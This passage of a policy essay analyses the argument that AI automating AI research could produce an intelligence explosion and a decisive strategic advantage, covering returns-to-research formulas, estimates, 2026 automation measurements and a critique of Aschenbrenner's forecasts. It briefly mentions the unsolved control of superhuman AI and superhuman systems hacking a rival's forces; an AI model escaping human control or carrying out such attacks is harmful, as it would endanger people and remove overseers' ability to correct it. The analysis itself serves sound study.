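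Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler compared the report with what had happened. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and he wrote that large language models had surprised him because one general system could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a single general agent would be too complicated to be attractive, and he now thought such agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

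The report's claims about research had held up well. Developers were using language models to produce training data for other language models and to give the feedback that trains them to behave acceptably. AI was helping to develop AI in these cases, without any system editing its own code. But Drexler noted that fully recursive basic research, in which AI systems advance AI with little human involvement, had not yet happened.

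### Could a gradual takeoff have a winner?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project might still gain a decisive strategic advantage in a takeoff that lasted years and involved many firms. He put the chance at 30% or more, even if AI turned out to be like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

He was answering people who said a winner would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can publish its discoveries or keep them secret, and can use its own secrets along with everything anyone has published. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world is discovering many times more.

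Christiano objected that the model left out trade. Companies constantly pay to use one another's private inventions without learning how they work. A project that hoards its inventions earns less, so it can afford fewer chips and less of other people's technology. Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, the British AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, which had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He later saw why this might not persuade Christiano. If AI makes the economy double every year, a project that lives on a fixed budget for three years ends up with an eighth of its original share of the economy, and its backers may have fallen behind too.

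One reader suggested that a project could get around this by selling the use of its AI while keeping the design secret, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now commonly do this by letting customers send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could instead tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. The project's budget would then grow as fast as the economy, without the project having to sell anything.

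Christiano's doubts were about companies, and he and Kokotajlo agreed about states. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo noted with some surprise that Christiano accepted that a major power might "pull ahead of others technologically and eventually be able to win a war handily". Christiano also expected this to take less and less time as technology sped up.

The difference in size explains much of this. One reader pointed out that a project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for about one part in 100,000 of the world economy. It would have to double about seventeen times to match the whole, whereas a country that produces an eighth of the world's output would need to double three times. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's people and income, and ruled it three years later. His example is a fair warning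 against measuring power by income, but Cortés also had the help of tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic, and a small AI project could not count on similar help.

Readers also disputed the historical claim that a thirty-year lead was once enough to conquer the world. Kokotajlo had suggested that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would beat everyone there. One reader thought its tanks would run out of fuel, because Europe in 1910 could not have supplied enough. The same reader brought up Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat despite its overwhelming technological advantage over opponents whose serious weapons mostly dated from a war that ended in 1989. Kokotajlo was unsure what this implied for AI. It suggests at least that defeating an army and controlling a country require different capabilities, and a decisive strategic advantage in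 Bostrom's sense requires both.

Kokotajlo eventually withdrew his main argument for a different reason. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He concluded that if a project produced only a small share of the general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard for it as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been for a country in the twentieth century.

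### When the loop accelerates

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could say how fast a laboratory full of automated researchers would improve. Applying economists' simple formula for research progress to software reduces part of the dispute to a question about two numbers.

Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given computer can do, and let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

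The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much less each researcher adds when more work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because they duplicate each other's efforts and some results have to wait for others. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 29%, unless research effort increases to make up for it.

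If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling software efficiency lets those computers run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with progress accelerating when r is above 1. Estimating r from data is a way to try to answer Yudkowsky's question about returns.

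The table compares two cases in which ideas get harder at the same rate and the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | about 93% | about 107% |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total time for 10 doublings | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
| Total time for 20 doublings | 5.6 years | 20.9 years |
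| Long-run result | infinite after about 7.5 years | growth continues, more and more slowly |

The figure of 7.5 years is the sum of an infinite series. Each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so the total is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 90 months. Physical limits would stop the process before software became infinitely efficient. For several years, a loop with r above 1 would look much like ordinary rapid progress. After ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times more efficient, the next doubling would still take three months.

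The slowing case also reaches a thousandfold improvement, but in seven years instead of just under four. A government worried about a rival might reasonably care more about that improvement than about whether the ratio is above or below 1.

Two loops with the same r can also run at very different speeds, because the pace depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2, but the formula takes almost fifteen years to diverge. The starting speed matters even more. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the case that diverges after 7.5 years would diverge after about fifteen months.

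Full automation might itself cause such a start, by adding a huge number of researchers at once. At λ = 0.6, a thousand times as much research effort would raise the pace of progress about 63-fold before the growing difficulty of finding new ideas began to slow it. A tenfold speed-up, roughly what Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024, would need about 46 times as much effort. Because r determines what happens after this initial burst, a sudden burst is possible even with r below 1, and a slow acceleration is possible with r above 1.

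### Estimates of r

To estimate r from history, researchers compare how much effort went into a field with how much its software improved. If total research effort doubled twice while software efficiency doubled three times, r was about 1.5. Effort is hard to measure because nobody records it directly, so researchers use substitutes such as the number of people publishing in the field.

Tom Davidson, who later joined Forethought, built an influential model of takeoff in 2023. In his model, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including research, and the returns seen in past hardware and software research determine how much further progress speeds up. Scott Alexander reports in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson predicted AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman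 AI would follow within another year. Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The predicted timing depends on more than the returns to research, since spending on AI and the quality of chips also grow in the model.

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. Their central estimate was about 1.4 for computer vision, above the threshold of 1, and a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. The Stockfish data are unusually good because its developers test every change, but the result is less relevant because a chess program is further from modern AI than an image classifier is.

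In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought started from the figure for computer vision and adjusted it. They raised it because better software makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run. They lowered it because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, which a software-only explosion would not have, and because returns may shrink as software approaches its limits. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. After allowing for the initial burst of effort and for how much room software has left to improve, they estimated a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that more than ten years would be.

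The central estimate happens to match the accelerating case in the table, but the range easily includes both cases. The adjustments are also matters of judgement, and any of them could be wrong by enough to move r across 1. The estimates are useful for ruling out confidence in either Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow or the view that diminishing returns must stop one.

### The shortage of computing power

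The formula so far counts researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. If a laboratory has millions of automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers may spend their time waiting for experiments.

A model can include this by letting research effort grow as *A*^s, so that each doubling of efficiency *A* produces s doublings of research effort. The loop then accelerates only if s × r is greater than 1. With r at 1.2, s has to exceed about 0.83. If thinking and experiments contribute equally and the supply of experiments is fixed, s is 0.5, and r would have to exceed 2. If no amount of thinking can replace an experiment, s is close to zero and progress slows no matter how capable the researchers become.

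Proponents of a software explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from experiments of a fixed size, doubling efficiency doubles the number it can run, and s returns to 1. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, which use as many chips as the company can spare, better software lets the company train larger models but not run more experiments.

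Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter in 2025 with data on the staff and computing budgets of leading AI companies. When they counted computing power in the ordinary way, researchers and chips appeared to be good substitutes for each other, which would allow an explosion, but when they counted it relative to the size of the largest models, the two were hardly substitutes, which would prevent one. The data came from only a few companies, each of which was hiring people and buying chips at the same time, so it is difficult to tell whether the people or the chips produced the progress.

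Christiano had made a related argument in his exchange with Kokotajlo. He did not think that rare, brilliant people talking to one another drove most progress in AI, and he expected computing power, energy and data to matter more as the field grew. Kokotajlo asked whether the project with the most computing power might then pull ahead. Christiano answered that a project with more than all the others combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and that they would then be discussing a coalition of states. If he is right, the shortage of chips makes it less likely that a single laboratory will pull far ahead, but a superpower still could.

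### Measurements in 2026

By 2026 there was some direct evidence of how far AI development had been automated, though most of it came from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gave the figures for code and for research decisions described at the start. In September the company reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to produce the ratings behind this measure.

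The rise is steep, but its effect on speed may be modest. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else went on at the old pace, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. The real speedup could be higher, since Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, or lower, since somebody has to check its output. The estimate also assumes that 26% of the work takes 26% of the time, which may not hold.

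Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capabilities report published with the model that September, is consistent with this. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration. This finding is also self-reported, and twofold is a high threshold. A laboratory whose research had sped up by half would not meet it, but over two years would gain a year's progress on a rival that had not sped up.

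An outside test suggests that the parts of the work that remain difficult lie beyond engineering. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

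There were only two cases, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that its models rarely improved on a researcher who had already chosen well. In both sets of results, the systems were better at carrying out research than at judging what was worth doing or believing. If people keep making those judgements, the time they take will limit how fast the rest of the research can go.

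In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that, for the loop as a whole, the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In the terms used above, s × r is still below 1. But r itself could still be above 1, because s is small while people do much of the work, and s could rise as they do less. With r at 1.2, the loop would become self-sustaining only once more than about 83% of each efficiency gain fed back into research.

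These measurements also don't show whether any laboratory is pulling away from the others. Determining that would require comparable figures from several companies in more than one country.

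## Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, 2024

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) put all five steps of the recursion argument into one dated forecast. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written mostly about rival projects. Shulman and Armstrong had described a race between states, but had not said when it might happen or how much faster research would become. Aschenbrenner wrote that the rivals would be the United States and China, that superintelligence would probably arrive by 2030, and that the United States had to win.

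Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company considered a leak of sensitive information. On 4 June he published 165 pages of essays, and at about the same time he launched a fund to invest in AGI. He stood to gain if other investors agreed with him, but he set out his main calculations so that readers could check them.

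Aschenbrenner wrote that the essays drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip" (gossip in San Francisco). Some steps of the argument rest on published measurements, but others rest on little more than that gossip.

### Straight lines to 2027

In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner claimed it was "strikingly plausible" that AI models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He based this on extrapolating two trends, which he measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

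The computing power used to train leading models had roughly tripled each year, mainly because companies spent more. Better algorithms had also reduced the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Epoch AI had measured this algorithmic progress for image recognition from 2012 to 2021, and its estimate for language models was similar but less certain. Together, the two trends multiplied "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by about ten each year.

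GPT-2, from 2019, could string together a few plausible sentences and had trouble counting to five. Aschenbrenner compared it to a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. GPT-4 had used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, with algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. He expected effective compute, which combines the two, to grow another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, enough for a second jump of the same size, from high-school student to expert. Growing tenfold a year for four years would give only a 10,000-fold increase, so reaching his figure seems to require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called plausible but less likely than a smaller one.

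Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting a model use tools or work through a problem in steps. He thought this would make chatbots more like remote workers.

Good data support the two trends, but not the comparison of models to students of different ages. A model can beat most high-school students in exams and still be unable to finish a week-long project, and Aschenbrenner agreed that GPT-4's abilities were uneven. His claim that a bigger training run will produce a competent researcher is therefore a judgement about what further scaling will bring.

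Aschenbrenner himself raised one serious obstacle to the trend, which was that companies were running out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public copy of the web held only about 30 trillion once duplicates were removed. He replied that people in the industry were confident they could get around this, and that better methods must exist because a person learns far more from a textbook than a model does. In June 2024 outsiders could not check whether the industry's confidence was justified, because the companies kept their results secret. That confidence has held up fairly well since, as companies have improved their models by training them to reason through problems at length.

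### A hundred million researchers

The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with I. J. Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine but stops the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile. Aschenbrenner gives the problem of control its own chapter and calls it unsolved, but his argument about speed does not depend on solving it.

Whereas Good had imagined one machine, Aschenbrenner calculated how many automated researchers a company could run on the chips he expected to exist in 2027. He gave the number of chips only as tens of millions of Nvidia A100 equivalents, but his total implies about 30 million.

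| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips | 30 million |
| Cost of running one chip | $1 an hour |
| Output for each dollar, at the price of GPT-4 Turbo | 33,000 tokens |
| Total output | 1 trillion tokens an hour |
| A person's thinking, at 100 tokens a minute | 6,000 tokens an hour |
| Equivalent number of people | 167 million, which he rounded to 200 million |
| The same, with half the chips kept for experiments | about 100 million |

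The result depends heavily on his guess about how fast a person thinks. If an AI system needed a hundred times as many tokens to do the same work, the number of automated researchers would fall to one million. Aschenbrenner said the exact numbers did not matter much, and he was right about this number, because a million would still outnumber a leading laboratory's research staff by thousands to one.

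He also wanted them to think faster. He took a rule from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a company can replace *k*³ copies of a model with one copy that runs *k*² times as fast. If *k* is 5, then 125 copies become one that is 25 times faster. He started with copies that already worked at five times human speed and arrived at about a million researchers working at roughly 100 times human speed. (The million seems to be a mistake. If each copy already does the work of five people, 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies, and the trade leaves 160,000.) He expected better algorithms to make the models 10 to 100 times faster anyway.

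A leading laboratory in 2024 had a few hundred people working on AI algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimated that automation would increase this research effort about a millionfold, but claimed only a tenfold speed-up in progress. Algorithms had been improving by half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude a decade. At ten times the pace, that decade of improvement would fit into one year. The result would be another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from a system already as good as an expert.

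Aschenbrenner's claim of a tenfold gain from a millionfold effort allows for an enormous amount of duplicated and wasted work. In the formula for research progress given earlier, it requires λ to be only about 0.17, far below the 0.6 used in the first example. But the gain still depends on the researchers being able to run the experiments they need.

### The bottlenecks he raised

Aschenbrenner thought the shortage of computing power for experiments was probably the most important obstacle. He agreed that, because of this shortage, a millionfold increase in effort would not produce a millionfold speed-up.

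But Aschenbrenner pointed out that researchers can test many ideas on small models. The first transformer took only eight chips and a few days to train. By 2027, he calculated, a leading company's cluster could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year. Automated researchers could also spend the equivalent of years checking an experiment before they ran it. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding careless bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He thought automated researchers would also develop better intuition, and described an intern whose supervisor could often predict an experiment's result without running it.

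The transformer is an example of a breakthrough that took little compute, but one success does not show how many other ideas work at small scale and then fail at large scale. The evidence for savings from fewer bugs comes from conversations, and the claim about intuition extends one intern's story to machines. None of this measures how much a fixed number of chips would yield if the number of researchers grew a millionfold. The tenfold figure is Aschenbrenner's intuition. He found it "hard to believe" that so many excellent researchers could not use the chips ten times better, and he may be right.

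Aschenbrenner also reported the best objection he had heard, which came from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the leading models if more researchers would speed up progress so much. His answer was that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that only a few thousand of them were good enough to count, that most had not been working on language models, and that they could not see the laboratories' unpublished methods. All of this could be true while Bradbury was also right, so the example does not settle much. Aschenbrenner added a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but had not pulled ahead, which is weak evidence even if true.

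Aschenbrenner accepted that the tasks AI could not yet do would slow down the rest of the work, and thought the delay would be a couple of years. He described a researcher's job as "fairly straightforward": read papers, think of ideas, test them, interpret the results and repeat. As evidence, he pointed out that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were simple changes to a model's design. But an idea that takes one line of code may have been hard to pick out from all the other one-line ideas. In the 2026 tests described earlier, AI systems did much better at the engineering than at choosing what to try or judging the results, which suggests he underrated this obstacle.

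Aschenbrenner had the most evidence on whether new ideas get harder to find. At the trend rate, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years. He estimated that the number of good researchers at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold over a similar period. If so, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would let a company run a hundred times as many automated researchers, far more than it would need for the next hundredfold gain. In the terms used earlier, his estimate puts r at about 2. He added that even if the returns were too low to keep the process going, a millionfold increase in effort would produce one very large burst of progress.

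Aschenbrenner took the efficiency trend from published data but guessed the tenfold growth in staff. He also credits all the progress to the staff. By his own figures, computing power grew about a hundredfold over the same four years, so some of the progress probably came from having more chips to experiment with. His estimate of the returns to researchers therefore assumes away part of the first obstacle.

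Aschenbrenner worried less about long training runs. A company could make only a few large ones in the year of the intelligence explosion, or it could use one of its five orders of magnitude of algorithmic gains to train faster, which would shorten a three-month run to about nine days.

### A thirty-year lead

Aschenbrenner expected the automated researchers to make the leading AI systems vastly smarter than people within about a year. Companies and governments would then use these systems to work on other subjects, including weapons. In "The Free World Must Prevail", he argued that a century's worth of military progress might happen in less than a decade.

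Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a lead is worth. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and months to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as before, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would produce a gap of that size.

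The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can destroy an army in the field, but technology was not the only difference between the sides. The coalition's crews were much better trained, and its aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein remained in power for another twelve years.

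The American lead was also in weapons that soldiers already had, and a lead in designs is worth less until somebody builds them. Aschenbrenner answered that AI would soon run robots, which would run factories, but he acknowledged that getting robots to work might take a few extra years.

That delay matters for his stronger claim, that a lead of only months could be decisive. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead produces a five-year gap in weapons, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. A rival six months behind would also have its own superintelligence before most of the leader's new weapons left the factory. For a lead this short, Aschenbrenner argued instead that if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in under a year, one side will have superhuman systems for a few months while the other does not. The leader might use them at once, perhaps by hacking the other side's forces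 and shutting them down.

So the claim about a lead of months depends mostly on attacks that need little new equipment. It could be true, but nobody knows whether even a superhuman hacker could disable the isolated systems that control nuclear weapons, let alone all of them at once. Aschenbrenner qualified this claim with "perhaps" and "plausible". He was more confident that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance.

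Bostrom had imagined a country that could disarm its rivals at the press of a button but had not explained how. Aschenbrenner suggested some methods. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones might slip across a border and sabotage missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cited Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, to show what missile defence could already do. The three or so that got through would have been a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads. None of his methods breaks a known law of physics, but each would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because nobody can rehearse disarming a nuclear power.

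Other critics object that most wars are limited, and that in limited wars political will and the resources each side commits often matter more than technology. The objection is fair for most wars but weaker against Aschenbrenner, who worried about a rival seeking total victory and about what governments would do if they merely feared such a rival.

### Secrets

A lead this valuable would also be a target for theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection even sooner than model weights, because companies were already inventing the methods that would lead to AGI. He warned that without better security, the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

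Aschenbrenner's emphasis on secrets helps with a problem in step 4. Kokotajlo had concluded that a follower shares most of the leader's acceleration if most new ideas are public. Aschenbrenner replied, in effect, that most new ideas were no longer public. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, and he thought academics contributed surprisingly little. He estimated that if American companies kept their secrets, they could gain an advantage equal to having 10 or even 100 times as much computing power.

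Aschenbrenner had some firm evidence that security at AI laboratories was poor. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0, on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of stopping the most capable states. American prosecutors had recently charged a Chinese national with stealing AI code from Google. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes well beyond such evidence when it calls it almost certain that China has already penetrated every leading laboratory.

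Aschenbrenner wanted data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, with researchers who had security clearances and worked in secure rooms. He argued that no private company could keep out a determined state by itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports that RAND, an American research organisation, had reached a similar view about model weights. Aschenbrenner thought a laboratory could protect its secret methods by limiting each one to a few dozen closely watched people. A later RAND study found that knowledge of such methods is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and is far harder to contain than weights.

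Rivals can also work out a secret for themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced key parts of OpenAI's then-newest model about two months after its release in 2024. An advantage in algorithms may therefore not last long, even if nobody steals them.

### China and "The Project"

In June 2024 the best Chinese models were well behind the best American ones, but Aschenbrenner warned against assuming they would stay behind. China could already make chips comparable to the A100, at perhaps two or three times the cost of equivalent performance from Nvidia. It had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, which would matter if the largest clusters needed 100 gigawatts. If China also stole the algorithms, it could catch up.

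Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful". In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating. With AI, a country that secretly broke the agreement might win outright, as Shulman and Armstrong had also warned. This is a better argument than Vinge's because it explains why even an agreement that every major power signed might fail. But it depends on the claim about months, and on inspectors being unable to detect cheating in time.

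Aschenbrenner instead proposed that the United States and its allies get about two years ahead. They could then pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make their systems safe, which they would not dare to do with a lead of two months. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, too, a leader that knows it is far ahead can take more precautions. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for limits on China's own AI.

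China would have to believe that promise just as it lost the means to enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that a rival would, and write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances about peaceful use. Aschenbrenner himself noted that rivals would have a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centres before its lead became permanent. A plan to get two years ahead would give them plenty of time to consider such an attack.

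Some critics doubt that either country could get so far ahead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either will keep a decisive lead for long. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have similar doubts because the gap between American and Chinese AI is small, probably a matter of months. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country with a small lead could leap ahead by fully automating its research. That is possible, but as the six-month example showed, the follower can make the same leap six months later unless something stops it.

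The recursion argument had never explained how a state would gain power from AI that a company built. Aschenbrenner addressed this in *The Project* by predicting that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to be slow to see the need and then act suddenly, as they had in March 2020, when the country shut down for Covid within weeks and Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

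Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls Aschenbrenner's proposal the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history and contrasts it with his professed faith in the private sector. This overstates the proposal a little, because Aschenbrenner wrote that the government need not own the laboratories and that its relations with them might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing. But he did want the government to be in command. He thought the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he trusted courts, elections and the armed forces' habit of obeying the law more than any company's board.

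Aschenbrenner listed generals' refusal to follow illegal orders as one safeguard. Elsewhere in the series, he warned that a dictator with a robot army would never have to fear a coup, because robots can be built to obey perfectly. An American president with such an army would have the same power, and Aschenbrenner did not explain what would replace the generals as a safeguard.

### Amodei's durable advantage

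Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar but briefer argument in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for health, science and poverty. He described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that cooperated. He thought the coalition might be able to turn this superiority into a durable advantage.

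In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay defending American limits on chip exports to China. He wrote, in a sentence Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a temporary lead could become durable "because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter AI systems". He presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. Even so, the head of a leading AI company was now using the recursion argument, which had begun among statisticians and novelists. Amodei also had an interest in the policy, since export controls hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

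A follower can use AI in the same way, so the lead would last only if something held the follower back. In Amodei's essay, the obstacle was a shortage of chips. He expected the most capable systems to need millions of them, which China might be unable to get. Aschenbrenner praised the export controls but thought keeping algorithms secret mattered much more.

Amodei was also more cautious about how quickly intelligence changes the world. He thought experiments, physical limits and human institutions would slow even a very capable AI. He estimated that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology might take 5 to 10. This is also about a tenfold speed-up, but he did not expect it to produce new medicines, or anything else, within months.

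### The 2027 date in late 2026

Critics disputed Aschenbrenner's forecast from the start. In August 2024, Kannegieter wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security* that it relied on assumptions that "demand further scrutiny". Dan Hendrycks thought Aschenbrenner had overestimated how fast algorithms improve, and that at the actual rate there should be no intelligence explosion. A year later, Hendrycks and Khoja called fully automated AI research the most plausible path to AI dominance. The two positions are compatible, since a government may have to prepare for something it thinks probably won't happen.

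Aschenbrenner's forecast ran to the end of 2027, so in October 2026 it was too early to call him right or wrong. The trends had mostly continued. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. That length grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, more than a thousandfold increase in four years. Clark points out that many of an AI researcher's tasks take only a few hours.

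These figures are for tasks that a system completes about half the time. It would complete a project of ten such tasks without a failure about once in a thousand attempts. It can do much better if a person or another AI system catches the failures, but checking for failures is part of a researcher's job.

Aschenbrenner also gave a slower schedule, to allow for the tasks that are hardest to automate. In it, AI would speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by at least 3 times in 2027 or 2028, and by at least 10 times in 2028 or 2029. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with the first stage of this schedule. The report makes his faster schedule, with AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028, look doubtful, because research would have to speed up far more in the next year than it had in the previous two. His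 prediction about the government also had little time left to come true, and the leading American developers were still separate, competing companies.

### A forecast that could help cause the race

Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim about The Project was descriptive, and that the government would take charge whether anyone liked it or not. *Against Aschenbrenner* rejects this and argues that his account of the danger makes that outcome more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity. Sears concluded that they treated these threats as problems of national defence, to be met with military strength and deterrence, rather than as a danger everyone shared.

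The same could happen with AI. If American officials believe that a few months' lead will decide who dominates the world, they have a reason to hurry, and so do Chinese officials who see them hurrying. Some readers worried that many officials would first learn about superintelligence from the essays, and would come to see it as a contest before they heard about any other danger.

Aschenbrenner's account of China supports this criticism. He considered it fortunate that Chinese leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, but he published 165 pages on why AGI would decide the balance of power. He could reply that China would notice anyway once AI companies earned the enormous sums he expected. In that case the essays could at most have made the race start sooner, but by his own reasoning a year or two matters a great deal.

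Aschenbrenner's favourite historical example has a similar lesson. He admired Leo Szilard for warning early about the atomic bomb and urging secrecy. Szilard and others pressed for an American bomb largely because they feared a German one. Their fear was reasonable in 1939, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. The fear still led the United States to build one, and the arms race that followed was with the Soviet Union.

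### Who read it

The essays quickly attracted readers outside the AI industry. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised them for a general audience within three weeks and cautioned that they were speculative. Kannegieter's criticism appeared in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In September the economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Aschenbrenner at a Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar.

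There is much less public evidence about readers in government. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and its footnotes link to a post by Ivanka Trump. She was a White House adviser during her father's first term but held no government post in 2024. Her post shows that the essays reached people close to a future president, but the evidence that they reached him or his officials, or changed anyone's mind, is only anecdotal. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a project much like the one Aschenbrenner had predicted, though the timing alone does not show that its members had read him.

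## What US government documents said, 2016 to 2024

For most of the period from 2016 to 2024, American officials said in public that the United States should win the race in AI because AI is useful to armies and businesses, China is investing heavily in it, and a country that falls behind in an important technology usually loses power. This reasoning does not depend on machines building better machines. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project therefore need not be a conclusion from the recursion argument, even though it looks like one.

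### The White House report of 2016

In October 2016 an Obama White House committee of officials from across the government published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It fairly described steps 1 to 3 of the recursion argument, mentioning predictions that AI systems would build ever more intelligent successors, leading to an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity". It described the danger as people losing control of the machines, and did not discuss one country having an intelligence explosion before the others.

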